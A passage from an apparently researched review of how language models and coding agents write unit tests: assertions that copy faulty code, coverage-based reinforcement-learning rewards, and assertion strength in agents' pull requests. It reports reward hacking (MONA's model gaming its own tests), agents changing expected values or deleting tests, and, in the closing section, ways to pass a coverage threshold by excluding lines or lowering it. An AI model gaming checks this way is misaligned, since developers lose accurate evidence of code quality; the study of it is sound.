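Konstantinou and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 24 Java repositories. They showed models a method, a test and a proposed assertion, and asked if the assertion was correct. In some cases they had planted a fault in the method. The assertion described the intended behaviour either way, so a model that understood the purpose of the code should have accepted it equally often. These are the shares of correct assertions that the models accepted when they could see the whole class:

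| Model | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model was less likely to accept a correct assertion when the code contradicted it. One model explained that a method was "expected to return -2", the value the faulty code returned. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change this tendency.

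GPT-5-mini, which the researchers added in a later revision, had the largest drop and was the most accurate model on correct code. A model that reads code more accurately may also be better at detecting when an assertion conflicts with that code. But GPT-5-mini still accepted 65% of the correct assertions on faulty code, so it was not judging assertions only by what the code does. Descriptive names also helped. The test name `shouldThrowForExistingPath` describes the expected behavior, and replacing such names with "test0" and "var0" lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

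Judging an assertion is easier to measure than writing a test, but it is a different task. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) therefore had five models write complete tests. The models had introduced the faults themselves while solving short Python programming tasks. The researchers repaired only tests that did not compile and left failing assertions alone, so any difference came from what the model had seen, not from a rule that tests must pass.

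Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When the model wrote the tests in the conversation where it had produced the faulty code, they detected about 14%. Showing the faulty code and the description together in a new conversation had a similar effect. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not bring detection back to the level reached with the description alone.

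### Why coverage misses the difference

The same experiment shows how little coverage says about this problem:

| Model | Line coverage, description only | Line coverage, description and faulty code | Drop in fault detection when the model saw the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.3% | 97.5% | 9.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% | 98.9% | 15.2 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.1% | 98.0% | 18.2 points |
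| GPT-5-mini | 96.6% | 96.7% | 12.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.7% | 95.3% | 10.7 points |

For GPT-4.1-mini, fault detection fell by 18.2 percentage points while coverage changed by about 0.1 points, so a developer looking only at coverage would have had no reason to prefer either set of tests.

The tests "50 gives 0" and "50 gives 5" make the same call to the shipping function and differ only in the assertion, so even a stricter coverage measure would score them the same. Without a correct version of the code, the only difference a tool can observe is that the wrong test passes.

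A coverage target may also increase the risk by directing the generator to lines that no test has reached, where no existing test contradicts a wrong assertion. Charoosaei and colleagues did not test a generator without a coverage target, so their experiment cannot show how much the target adds to the risk.

### Specifications as a source of expected values

If the code cannot be trusted, a test's expected value has to come from somewhere else. Mughal and Bilal consider a written specification the best-supported source when a project has one. Results differ between studies on how much a specification helps when the model can also see the faulty code.

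In the experiment with the models' own faults, Konstantinou and colleagues found that adding the task description to the code improved detection by an average of only 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The models apparently relied on the code and made little use of the description. On one task collection, even deliberately vague descriptions without code gave better results than the full description with the code.

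Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, found a much larger benefit from adding a description. Averaged over three collections of programming tasks, tests written from faulty code alone detected 23% of the bugs. With the description, they detected 38%, close to the 41% for the description alone. But the researchers measured detection on faulty programs chosen separately from those they showed the models. A test that copied one program's mistake could still catch a different mistake in another, which may explain some of the disagreement.

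Hiding the code does not guarantee a correct assertion either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* took test inputs that already triggered a fault and had models write new assertions from the task description alone. The original tests had triggered roughly a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. The new assertions raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. Detection improved only in test suites selected with mutants, not in those selected for coverage. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that only the assertions had changed, which would account for unchanged coverage but not for unchanged detection.

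A model may also ignore documentation that it receives. Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, studied three systems that predict whether a Java test should expect an exception. Deleting the parts of the documentation that say when a method throws an exception lowered accuracy by at most 0.54 percentage points, even among the cases that originally had such documentation. One system's predictions often depended on superficial features such as line breaks. The systems used models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. But the same problem could affect exception tests, which were common among the fault-enforcing tests in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

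A pull request's title and description are often the closest thing it has to a specification. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that runs generated tests on the code before and after a change, then uses a model to judge whether any difference in output fits the purpose stated in that text. One SciPy pull request was supposed to add support for another type of array to an entropy function. After the change, the function returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same numbers. Testora reported this as unintended because the description mentioned no change to the calculation.

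Testora found 19 such regressions in popular Python projects. Pradel reported 13 of them, and developers had confirmed ten. When Testora judged whether differences were intended, 58% of its warnings were right, and it caught 60% of the unintended differences. A short description can't settle every case, but it gives the model a reason to question the code. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025) also draw on what developers write. They use the message that accompanies a code change to generate test inputs for programs that read formats such as XML.

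This approach conflicts in practice with coverage feedback, because a generator normally needs to see the code to target an uncovered line, and the code may then influence the expected value. The conflict hardly arose on the short tasks above, where descriptions alone led to line coverage of 96% to 99%. In a project like SciPy, reaching every changed line without seeing the code would probably be much harder. One workaround is to show the model the code when it chooses the input and hide the code when it writes the assertion.

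### Real bugs and human readers

Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults are an imperfect substitute for real bugs. When they examined the fault-revealing tests by hand, they found that many concerned obvious and unrealistic mutations. They had also kept only faults that a model could detect when given both versions of the code. Both facts suggest that the share of fault-revealing tests would be lower for real bugs. The change in the share of fault-enforcing tests is harder to predict, because a test that never triggers a subtle bug is weak but does not enforce the bug.

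Huang and colleagues studied 41 cases of real bugs from established Python projects, each with the code before and after a repair. Tests generated from the repaired code detected 13.5% of the bugs, while tests generated from the faulty code detected 7.1%. The sample is small and selective, because the researchers started with 993 cases and kept only those for which the models wrote any correct tests. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiments with planted faults, and it is consistent with the fault-enforcing tests that CoverUp and Cover-Agent produced for students' programs.

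*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers took developers' tests for 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions, and asked two models to write new ones. When the models saw the whole faulty class, about 54% of their attempts failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Models can therefore often work out the intended behaviour despite a bug. In one case, a comment described an independent copy of an object, but the code let the copy share data with the original. However, developers had already chosen inputs that triggered the bugs, which gave the models a large advantage over a generator that aims for coverage and has to find such inputs itself.

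Human reviewers are the other possible safeguard. The experiment in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas simulates a developer who accepts every passing test unread, which is pessimistic for projects with careful review. Zhou and colleagues submitted 12 of ChaCo's tests to the same three projects, and maintainers had merged eight by the time of publication. The tests also exposed two previously unknown bugs in SciPy, which the developers fixed. ChaCo accepts only passing tests, so somebody presumably noticed that the behaviour these tests asserted was wrong.

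A reviewer would probably question a test requiring a function to fail with its default settings, but the wrong entropy value is much harder to spot. SciPy's developers had merged the change that introduced it without noticing, and a test asserting 2.5285 would have looked as plausible as one asserting 2.3588.

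## Models trained by reinforcement learning to raise coverage

TestGen-LLM, CoverUp and Cover-Agent use coverage to decide which tests to keep, but they don't change the language model that writes the tests. Reinforcement learning does change the model, so if a useless test earns a high reward during training, the model becomes more likely to write similar tests for every function it sees afterwards.

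*PyTester* (2024), an early attempt, trained a model to write Python tests from a description of what a function should do. The reward depends on whether the test is valid Python, whether it works on a correct reference solution, and what percentage of that solution's lines it runs. Liang and colleagues point out that the trained model can work from a description and a function signature, although its training relied on the reference code.

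### How the training works

Most of the newer systems use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a function and writes several test suites for it. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program runs each suite and computes its reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each suite. Some versions also divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from the average.
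4. The training adjusts the model so that suites above the average become more likely and suites below it less likely.
5. A small penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

> advantage = (reward of this suite − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a model writes the five test sets from the shipping example for the corrected function, where an order of 50 ships free. A passing test set receives a reward equal to its branch coverage, from 0 to 1, and a test set with a wrong assertion receives −1.5. The five rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

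| Test set | Result on the correct code | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no assertions | passes | 1 | +0.5 |
| B: neither result is None | passes | 1 | +0.5 |
| C: 60 gives 0; 10 gives 5 | passes | 1 | +0.5 |
| D: as C, and 50 gives 5 | fails | −1.5 | −2 |
| E: as C, and 50 gives 0 | passes | 1 | +0.5 |

Training on correct code helps here because set D loses reward for its wrong expected fee, while set E keeps its full reward. CoverUp would reject set E if it ran on the faulty function. But the training encourages sets A and B as much as C and E. If the group contained only those four, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

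An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each reward with a prediction learned by a second network, called a critic, instead of with a group average. TestCTRL, a 2025 system, uses PPO to train a model on coverage feedback and has the model reason step by step before it writes a test.

### TestDecision: a reward for each new line

A suite can contain five tests that all run the same code. To discourage such repetition, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TestDecision*, reward one test at a time for what it adds to the tests before it:

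> reward = newly covered lines ÷ lines that no earlier test had covered

A test that does not compile or run earns 0. The paper calls this condition "assertion validity", so a failed assertion probably also earns 0. The prompt marks the uncovered lines with a comment and asks the model to check what they do, but the reward does not depend on whether it does so.

In the version of the shipping function with two "return" statements, a first test with an order of 60 runs three of the four lines and earns 0.75. A second test with an order of 10 runs the remaining line and earns 1, with or without an assertion. A third test with an order of exactly 50 runs no new line.

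Rewarding each step separately could be short-sighted, because the best next test does not always belong to the best suite. Wang and colleagues defend it with a mathematical property called submodularity: the larger a suite already is, the less a given test can add to it. Suppose a function has 12 lines, the suite may contain two tests, and there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Lines it runs | Gain as the first test | Gain after R |
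|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Q | 7 to 12 | 6 | 2 |
| R | 3 to 10 | 8 | none |

Taking the largest gain first means choosing R and then P or Q, which covers 10 lines, or 83% of the 12 that P and Q would cover together. A 1978 theorem guarantees that always taking the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total, provided that adding a test never lowers the total and the gains shrink in this way.

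The theorem assumes that the best available test is chosen at every step, but a trained model may fail to write that test. This may be why Amayuelas and colleagues got poor results on code that needs several preparatory steps when they always chose the largest immediate gain. The theorem also applies to killed mutants, so it supports building a suite step by step but gives no reason to prefer coverage as the measure. Wang and colleagues chose line coverage because it is faster to compute than a mutation score, which took 76.5 seconds on average, too long to repeat throughout training.

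They trained and tested the system on ULT, a collection of 3,909 real Python functions, keeping 30% of them for the final evaluation. Each model wrote five tests per function. All the models in this table except GPT-5.2 started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Tests that run without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
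| Untrained | 51.4% | 43.2% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Trained to imitate good tests | 54.1% | 45.4% | 37.3% | 24.0% |
| TestCTRL | 43.1% | 56.0% | 35.3% | 12.0% |
| TestDecision | 69.7% | 65.9% | 57.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.4% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 70.6% |

TestDecision's mutation score rose by 23 points, about as much as its branch coverage, so there is no sign that the training produced tests that check less. Much of the improvement probably came from four times as many tests running without errors, because a test that does not run cannot kill a mutant. The marked lines helped too, since adding them and the step-by-step procedure to the untrained model's prompt raised line coverage to 59.3%.

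The model trained by reinforcement learning has almost the same coverage as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 kills 9 percentage points more mutants. GPT-5.2's tests may have stronger assertions or inputs that expose more faults, but the published figures don't show which.

TestDecision's tests also detected more bugs on programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, finding 32.5% of them, compared with 20.5% for the untrained model and 24.0% for TestCTRL. The models saw a correct solution when they wrote these tests, so the result is little evidence of how well they find bugs in code they are given. Wang and colleagues trained the TestCTRL version themselves, and its line coverage fell even though its branch coverage rose, which is odd enough that its figures call for caution.

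### CVeDRL: a reward for branches

*CVeDRL* trains a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to help choose among programs that a language model has written for the same task. If there are a hundred candidates, the trained model writes test suites for them, and the program that passes the most suites is selected.

During training, the model writes tests for correct solutions. The base reward has three levels:

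| Result of running the tests | Reward |
|---|---|
| The tests crash | −2 |
| The tests run, but an expected value is wrong | −1.5 |
| The tests pass | branch coverage, from 0 to 1 |

The model gets another point for the right format, a block of Python code with at least one class based on Python's standard test class, and loses a point for the wrong format. Neither rule requires an assertion. In a worked example from the paper, the log lists three assertions, but the total of 2.0 is one point for format and one for full coverage.

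With this reward, the model favoured tests of ordinary inputs and overlooked many boundary conditions. Each additional percentage point of coverage earned the same, although the last few branches are usually the hardest to reach. The researchers therefore replaced plain coverage with an exponential curve:

> reshaped reward = (exp(α × coverage) − 1) ÷ (exp(α) − 1)

A larger α puts more of the reward on gains near full coverage. If α were 3, for example, raising coverage from 50% to 60% would add about 0.08 to the reward, and raising it from 90% to 100% would add about 0.27. If the reward were coverage itself, each increase would add 0.10.

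In the published comparison on MBPP+, a collection of short Python tasks, the new curve raised branch coverage from 89.8% to 96.8%. This gain is hard to explain because the paper's training settings list only two suites per prompt. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better suite the same advantage whether it leads by 0.01 or by 1. The curve never changes which of two passing suites scores higher, so it should have had almost no effect. Perhaps these runs used larger groups, or the difference came from chance variation between training runs.

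The new curve also helps only with boundary conditions that have their own branch, and the order of 50 in the shipping function doesn't have one.

### Why another assertion can only cost reward

The base reward's implications for assertions, calculated here from its formula, are not a finding of the paper.

Take a suite that covers 95% of the branches and is certain to pass. It earns 0.95. Now add an assertion that runs no new branch and has a 90% chance of being right:

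> expected reward = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.855 − 0.15 = 0.705

A second assertion with the same chance lowers the expected reward to 0.48, if the two are right or wrong independently. For an assertion that is right with probability p, the general rule is:

> change in expected reward = −(1 − p) × (coverage + 1.5)

The result is never positive, and it is 0 only if the assertion is certain to be right. In the group comparison, a suite with an extra assertion and the same coverage can at best match the score of a suite without it. Weak assertions therefore lower the expected reward the least.

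A new call with an assertion can still increase the expected reward if it reaches new branches. If it raises coverage from 50% to 100% and the assertion has a 90% chance of being right, the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The gain comes entirely from the call, which would earn 1 without the assertion, provided it does not crash.

CVeDRL's final reward also depends on the code's difficulty, measured by a score D between 0 and 1 that is computed before training. A passing suite receives the reshaped coverage multiplied by 1 + D, and a wrong expected value incurs a penalty of 2 − D. Even with these changes, an assertion that adds no coverage cannot raise the expected reward.

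This pressure does not necessarily lead to tests without assertions. The model already tends to write assertions when training starts, and GRPO can only favour suites that the model generates. If every suite in a group contains assertions, training can favour suites with fewer or safer assertions, but not suites with none.

### The published results

These are the average numbers of assertions per suite, with branch coverage in brackets:

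| Task collection | Same model before training | CVeDRL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 4.38 (73.2%) | 2.41 (97.5%) | 5.35 (96.9%) |
| MBPP+ | 3.48 (90.1%) | 3.13 (97.4%) | 6.12 (96.9%) |
| LeetCode | 3.76 (61.5%) | 2.84 (91.6%) | 5.77 (83.6%) |

On HumanEval+, CVeDRL has slightly higher coverage than GPT-4o with fewer than half as many assertions. The researchers consider a low count better because it avoids redundant checks. They suggest that the model writes only as many assertions as it needs for coverage because each additional one might fail, which is the same incentive as in the derivation.

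The missing assertions were not necessarily redundant, since two checks on the same branch can differ greatly in value, as the orders of 10 and 50 show. The paper reports neither mutation scores nor how many of the remaining assertions are weak.

After the same training, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote more assertions per suite on MBPP+ (4.96, up from 4.13) and only slightly fewer on HumanEval+ (3.79, down from 3.97). Other effects of the training can outweigh the incentive to write fewer assertions.

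For its intended job, the small model clearly improved. These are the shares of HumanEval+ tasks for which each method picked a correct program:

| Method of choosing | Programs by Llama 3 8B | Programs by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.4% | 82.6% |
| Tests by the untrained model | 55.8% | 83.0% |
| Tests by CVeDRL | 72.1% | 87.1% |
| Tests by CodeRM, a model 13 times as large | 72.1% | 86.5% |

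CodeRM learned from examples of tests and writes 7.15 assertions per suite, but it does no better than CVeDRL. CVeDRL probably improved mainly because its tests became more accurate. On HumanEval+, the share of its tests that pass rose from 34% before training to 86%. A test with a wrong expected value can make a correct program lose a vote.

Voting also favours short suites, because one wrong assertion makes a correct program fail the whole suite. Suppose each assertion has an 86% chance of being right and coverage is 97.5%. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, a suite with one assertion is then 70 percentage points more likely to pass a correct program than a wrong one. The gap is 71 points with two assertions and 47 with five.

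In the experiments, CVeDRL could draw on up to a hundred suites per program, although about ten were enough for most of the benefit. If one suite omits a check, another may include it. A developer who adds a single suite to a project has no other suites to make up for the omission.

The researchers write that the tests filter out incorrect programs well but cannot establish that a program is correct, and they propose adding mutants in future work. Their theoretical analysis uses branch coverage as the probability that a test reaches a faulty path. It assumes that a correct assertion will then expose the fault, but Set C for the shipping function shows that this is not always true.

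### Scoring tests without running them

A reward can also come from the text of a test. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) present such a method, RLSQM, in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*. They first had Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, write tests for about 62,000 C# methods. Of these tests, 31% had no assertion and 37% never called the method they were supposed to test.

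RLSQM rewards tests that contain assertions. In the simplest form of its reward, a test scores −1 if its syntax is wrong, 0 if the syntax is right but a chosen property is missing, and 1 if the property is present. The property can be an assertion, a call to the right method, a comment or a descriptive name, and the researchers can add the scores for several properties together. After training, up to 23.2% more tests contained assertions.

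With this reward, set A for the shipping function would score 0 and the other four sets would each score 1. The reward separates tests with no checks from the rest, which coverage cannot do, but an assertion that the result "is not None" scores the same as one that checks for the exact fee. RLSQM also doesn't measure coverage or whether the tests pass.

To save time, *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to predict the results of execution instead of running the tests. The model is given the code, the existing tests and a new test, and makes three yes-or-no predictions: whether the new test runs successfully, whether it adds line coverage, and whether it kills more mutants. A version with 22 billion parameters evaluated all the samples in under three hours, while building and running them took several days.

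The predictions are only moderately accurate. The best version has an average F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean no mistakes. On newer tests by other language models, its scores for the individual questions ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. Averages can also hide large errors for individual programming languages. Overall, 36% of GPT-5's tests were useful, close to the predicted 33%. But the share was 67% in Go, against a prediction of 41%, and 7% in Java, against a prediction of 27%.

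Bruches and colleagues have not yet used the predictor as a reward in training. Doing so would add a new weakness, because a test generator could learn to write tests that the predictor scores highly but that aren't useful. When the reward is measured coverage, a test must at least run the code to earn it.

### Fuzzing and hardware verification

Coverage rewards are less risky when the model does not write the checks. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes or similar failures. CovRL-Fuzz, from 2024, trains a language model to produce such inputs for JavaScript interpreters. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, the model's reward favours inputs that reach rarely covered code and penalises invalid inputs. The model cannot improve its score by leaving out assertions, because a separate detector checks for failures. However, this detector,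 a type of implicit oracle, misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash or similar failure.

Hardware engineers divide the work in a similar way. They simulate a chip design, feed it input signals and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. *CovR* (Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda, 2026) trains a language model with GRPO to write only the inputs. A well-formed answer earns 0.02, a successful simulation adds 0.13, and coverage adds as much as 0.85. *CHORUS* (2026) uses a simpler reward for the same kind of task. The reward is 1 plus the coverage if the simulator returns a valid coverage report, and 0 otherwise.

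CovR's training raised one model's coverage score for a single attempt from 67% to 88% on 203 hardware designs. About 10 of those 21 points came from reinforcement learning, and the rest came from earlier training on examples.

The effect on finding faults was much smaller. Abdelatty and colleagues used the trained model and a loop that refines its inputs in two existing verification systems. Coverage rose by an average of 19 percentage points, but the share of generated test environments that caught every planted mutant rose by only 1.2 points. Missing one mutant counts as a failure, so this measure may not show smaller improvements.

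A separate oracle can also be wrong. In the same experiment, the share of test environments that accepted a bug-free design fell by 4.5 points on average. Abdelatty and colleagues attribute this to the new inputs exposing errors in the reference models, which language models had written. Finding these errors is useful, and it was possible only because the expected outputs did not come from the design under test.

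### Has a model been caught gaming a coverage reward?

Reward hacking means that a model learns to score well in a way its designers did not intend. It remains a prediction for models trained on coverage rewards, and the papers on TestDecision, CVeDRL and CovR document no case of it. *Ockhamareto* rewards killed mutants instead of coverage, so its results cannot show whether coverage rewards lead to hacking. *CVeDRL* states that its combination of rewards makes hacking less likely but does not measure this. The survey of rewards for software tasks links reward hacking to rewards from learned judges, not to coverage.

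The closest documented behaviour comes from RLSQM. When Steenhoek and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Codex model, it began to write repetitive assertions or comments, or empty tests. They describe this as unstable training and reduced it by first training the model on a selection of good tests. Repeated assertions and comments look like a way to satisfy the text-based reward, but empty tests fit that explanation less well.

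*MONA* (2025) reports clearer hacking, but with a different reward. A model wrote tests and then code, and the reward for the code depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit the link between the two steps. The experiment shows that models can learn to game tests they write themselves, but not that they do so to raise coverage, because the reward was a pass rate.

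The missing evidence would not be hard to collect. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends that researchers watch during training for the point where the reward keeps rising but the real goal stops improving. For a coverage reward, they could track mutation scores and the share of weak or missing assertions at each stage of training. TestDecision comes closest to such a check, with mutation scores that were higher after training than before.

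## Tests that coding agents add to open-source projects

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and edits a project's files and runs commands to complete a task. Agents now write many of the tests in open-source projects, often along with the code under test. Outsiders rarely know what rewards were used to train these models, but the agents' pull requests are public, so researchers can examine what the tests check.

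Banik and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. They found only weak checks or none in 80.2% of the changes to test files.

### How the study classified the checks

The researchers identified test files by their names, folders and file types. If an agent had changed the same file several times within a pull request, they combined the changes, which left 86,156 to classify. A program searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing tools and put each change into one of eight categories. For the shipping function, they could look like this:

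| Category | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | calls the function with an order of 10 | weak |
| Existence | the fee is not None | weak |
| True or false only | `assertTrue(fee)`, which any fee above 0 satisfies | weak |
| Calls to a stand-in | the checkout called the shipping function | weak |
| Snapshot | the output matches a stored copy | weak |
| Value | the fee for 10 equals 5 | strong |
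| Error, content or type | a negative order raises an error | strong |
| Several strong kinds | both of the previous two | strong |

To validate the categories, two of the researchers independently labelled 384 changes. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The program's categories matched the human labels for 86.7% of the sample.

"Strong" describes only the form of a check. An assertion that an order of 50 must cost 5 counts as strong because it compares exact values, even though it enforces the shop's bug.

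### Why 80% is probably too high

The program saw only the lines that an agent had added. If an agent changed one line of setup in a file full of good assertions, the change counted as having no assertion. A file in a test folder may also contain only helper code. And a test can leave its check to a function defined elsewhere:

```python
def test_small_order():
    check_fee(10, 5)
```

If `check_fee` compares the two amounts, this test is as good as one with a visible assertion, but the search finds no assertion if the helper is in another file. The classification recognises common ways of writing tests that require an exception, but a pattern search may also miss an unusual one.

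The results for newly created files are fairer because the program saw their full contents. The share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so its results heavily influence the overall figure.

These differences may not come from the models, because developers use the agents in different projects and for different tasks, and the comparison does not adjust for this. Strong checks appeared in 18.2% of test changes for new features, 25.6% of those for bug fixes and 24.9% of those for testing tasks. Banik and colleagues suspect that training rewards plausible-looking code more than code that checks the right behaviour. Pull requests are not enough to confirm this, because they do not include the training reward or, in most cases, the full instructions.

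### Whether developers merged the tests

At first sight, developers seemed to prefer pull requests with weak checks. The researchers rated each pull request by its best test file and compared the merge rates:

| Pull requests | Only weak checks | Several strong kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 72.6% | 59.7% |
| Claude Code | 52% | 62% |
| Copilot | 44% | 49% |
| Testing tasks, all agents | 77% | 81% |

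For both Claude Code and Copilot, pull requests with strong checks were merged more often. The overall figures show the opposite, partly because they combine agents with very different merge rates. Pull requests with several strong kinds of check also added 4.2 times as much code, received 2.4 times as many reviews and comments, and belonged to projects with 3.8 times as many stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Part of the difference in size arises because each pull request was rated by its best test file, so one with many test files had more chances to include a strong one.

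After adjusting for agent, size, popularity, type of task and programming language, Banik and colleagues found that pull requests with several strong kinds of check had 1.28 times the odds of being merged. If the chance of merging were otherwise 60%, it would be about 66% with these checks. The adjustment cannot rule out other causes, such as more experienced developers both requesting better tests and getting more of their changes accepted. Before adjustment, 72.6% of the pull requests with weak visible checks were merged.

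### How tests by human developers compare

Banik and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results cannot show whether people in the same projects write better tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison for 391 Java projects. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests from January 2025 to April 2026, of which 18,375 showed traces of a coding agent.

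Comparing overall test rates for agents and humans can mislead, because agents are more common in some projects than in others. Suppose humans include tests in 80% of their pull requests in one project and 20% in another, while agents do so in 90% and 30%. Agents include tests more often in both projects. But if 90% of human pull requests are in the first project and 90% of agent pull requests are in the second, the combined rates are 74% for humans and 36% for agents.

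The real data had a milder version of this problem. Across all projects combined, agents changed test code in 60.1% of their pull requests and humans in 59.4%. When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of the same size within a typical project, the figures were 55.0% for agents and 45.8% for humans.

Of the individual new tests in agent pull requests, 6.4% contained no explicit check, compared with 10.6% in human ones. Agent tests were also less likely to lack a check when compared with human tests from the same project. The researchers did not count checks inside helper functions, which humans used more often (in 24.8% of tests, against 20.6% for agents), so this may explain part of the gap. The tests were otherwise similar, and those with assertions had an average of 2.39 in agent pull requests and 2.36 in human ones.

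The 6.4% and the 80.2% are compatible. Milanese and colleagues examined complete test functions instead of added lines, and they accepted any assertion, so "the fee is not None" would pass. They also covered only Java, only merged work and a later period, in which agents may have improved. Their agent pull requests include work that people edited, and some of the human ones may contain undetected agent code. The study is good evidence that agents do not omit checks more often than people do in these projects, but it provides little evidence about how strong the checks are.

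Two smaller comparisons also find no large gap. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) studied ten TypeScript projects. In the nine that had both agent and human tests, agents' tests contained a median of two assertions and human tests one, at nearly the same length. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) classified 85.4% of the assertions in agents' Python tests as strong, compared with 88.1% in human tests. These percentages are shares of assertions, so tests with none did not lower either figure.

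Jhanglani and colleagues concede that the direct Python comparison is invalid because the program did not properly recognise the plain `assert` statements that pytest users write. It found assertions in only 1,730 of 24,941 human files. The study also found that agents used standard edge cases more often than humans did. For example, 27.7% of agent results included zero as an input, against 11.2% for humans. Such values can expose real bugs, but they would not lead an agent to test the shop's order of 50.

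In the Java data, the structure of tests varied more between projects than between agents and humans, so the project may matter more than who writes the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about coding agents, has noticed that agents follow the patterns of a project's existing tests without being prompted, and that their tests tend to be of similar quality. If so, an agent in a project with many assertion-free tests will probably write more of them.

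### Adding tests and maintaining them

Agents differ from humans more clearly in what they do with existing tests. Milanese and colleagues found that, among pull requests that changed tests, those by agents were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than those by humans to add tests, depending on the context. They were 5 to 8 points less likely to modify existing tests and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete them. Fewer modifications and deletions could help useless tests, or tests that enforce faulty behavior, survive, although the study did not measure this.

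Agents may also overlook outdated tests that still pass. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that passed without checking the updated behaviour. The agents worked from error messages, which passing tests don't produce.

Earlier research also found agents changing expected values or deleting tests to remove a failure. Milanese and colleagues looked for existing tests that had lost all their explicit checks, an obvious sign of such weakening. This happened to 0.79% of the tests that agents modified and 0.49% of those that humans modified. The cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some developers may have moved the checks into helper functions, so the researchers draw no conclusion about whether agents weaken tests more often than humans.

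### How much code the agents' tests reach

The Java data do not fit the idea that agents learned to pursue coverage at the expense of checks, which should produce tests that run a lot of code and check little of it. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build and run, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the production code that agents and humans had changed. When a pull request changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they ran, though only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

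Agents' tests often add no coverage of the code they change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. Where agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised this coverage in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. The remaining tests may still be useful, because a test can check already covered code more thoroughly.

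Yoshimoto and colleagues could measure coverage in three of their projects. Agents raised coverage more than humans did in two of them, and humans raised branch coverage more in the third. Every average change was below a quarter of a percentage point, and each project had fewer than 30 agent commits with coverage data.

None of this shows how the models were trained. People choose the tasks, correct the results and decide what to merge, so even a strong tendency learned in training could be hard to see in the finished code.

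### Changing the measurement instead of the tests

Many projects set a coverage threshold and block changes that fall below it. An agent can get past the threshold by writing tests, but it can also change what the tool counts or how much the project requires. Take the shipping function with two "return" statements, a single test with an order of 60, and a threshold of 80%. The test runs three of four lines, so the project fails its own check. Any of these changes would make it pass:

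| Change | Line coverage | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Add a test with an order of 10 | 4 of 4 lines, 100% | 80% |
| Mark the last line with `# pragma: no cover` | 3 of 3 lines, 100% | 80% |
| Delete the last line | 3 of 3 lines, 100% | 80% |
| Lower the threshold | 3 of 4 lines, 75% | 75% |

The comment in the second row makes coverage.py leave the line out of its count. A settings file can also exclude whole files. If the last line were deleted, the function would return None for small orders, but the only test would still pass.

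All these changes can be legitimate. Some code cannot run on the test machine, and removing unused code is good practice. Whether they are legitimate depends on whether the agent had a reason other than meeting the threshold, and the changed files often don't show that.

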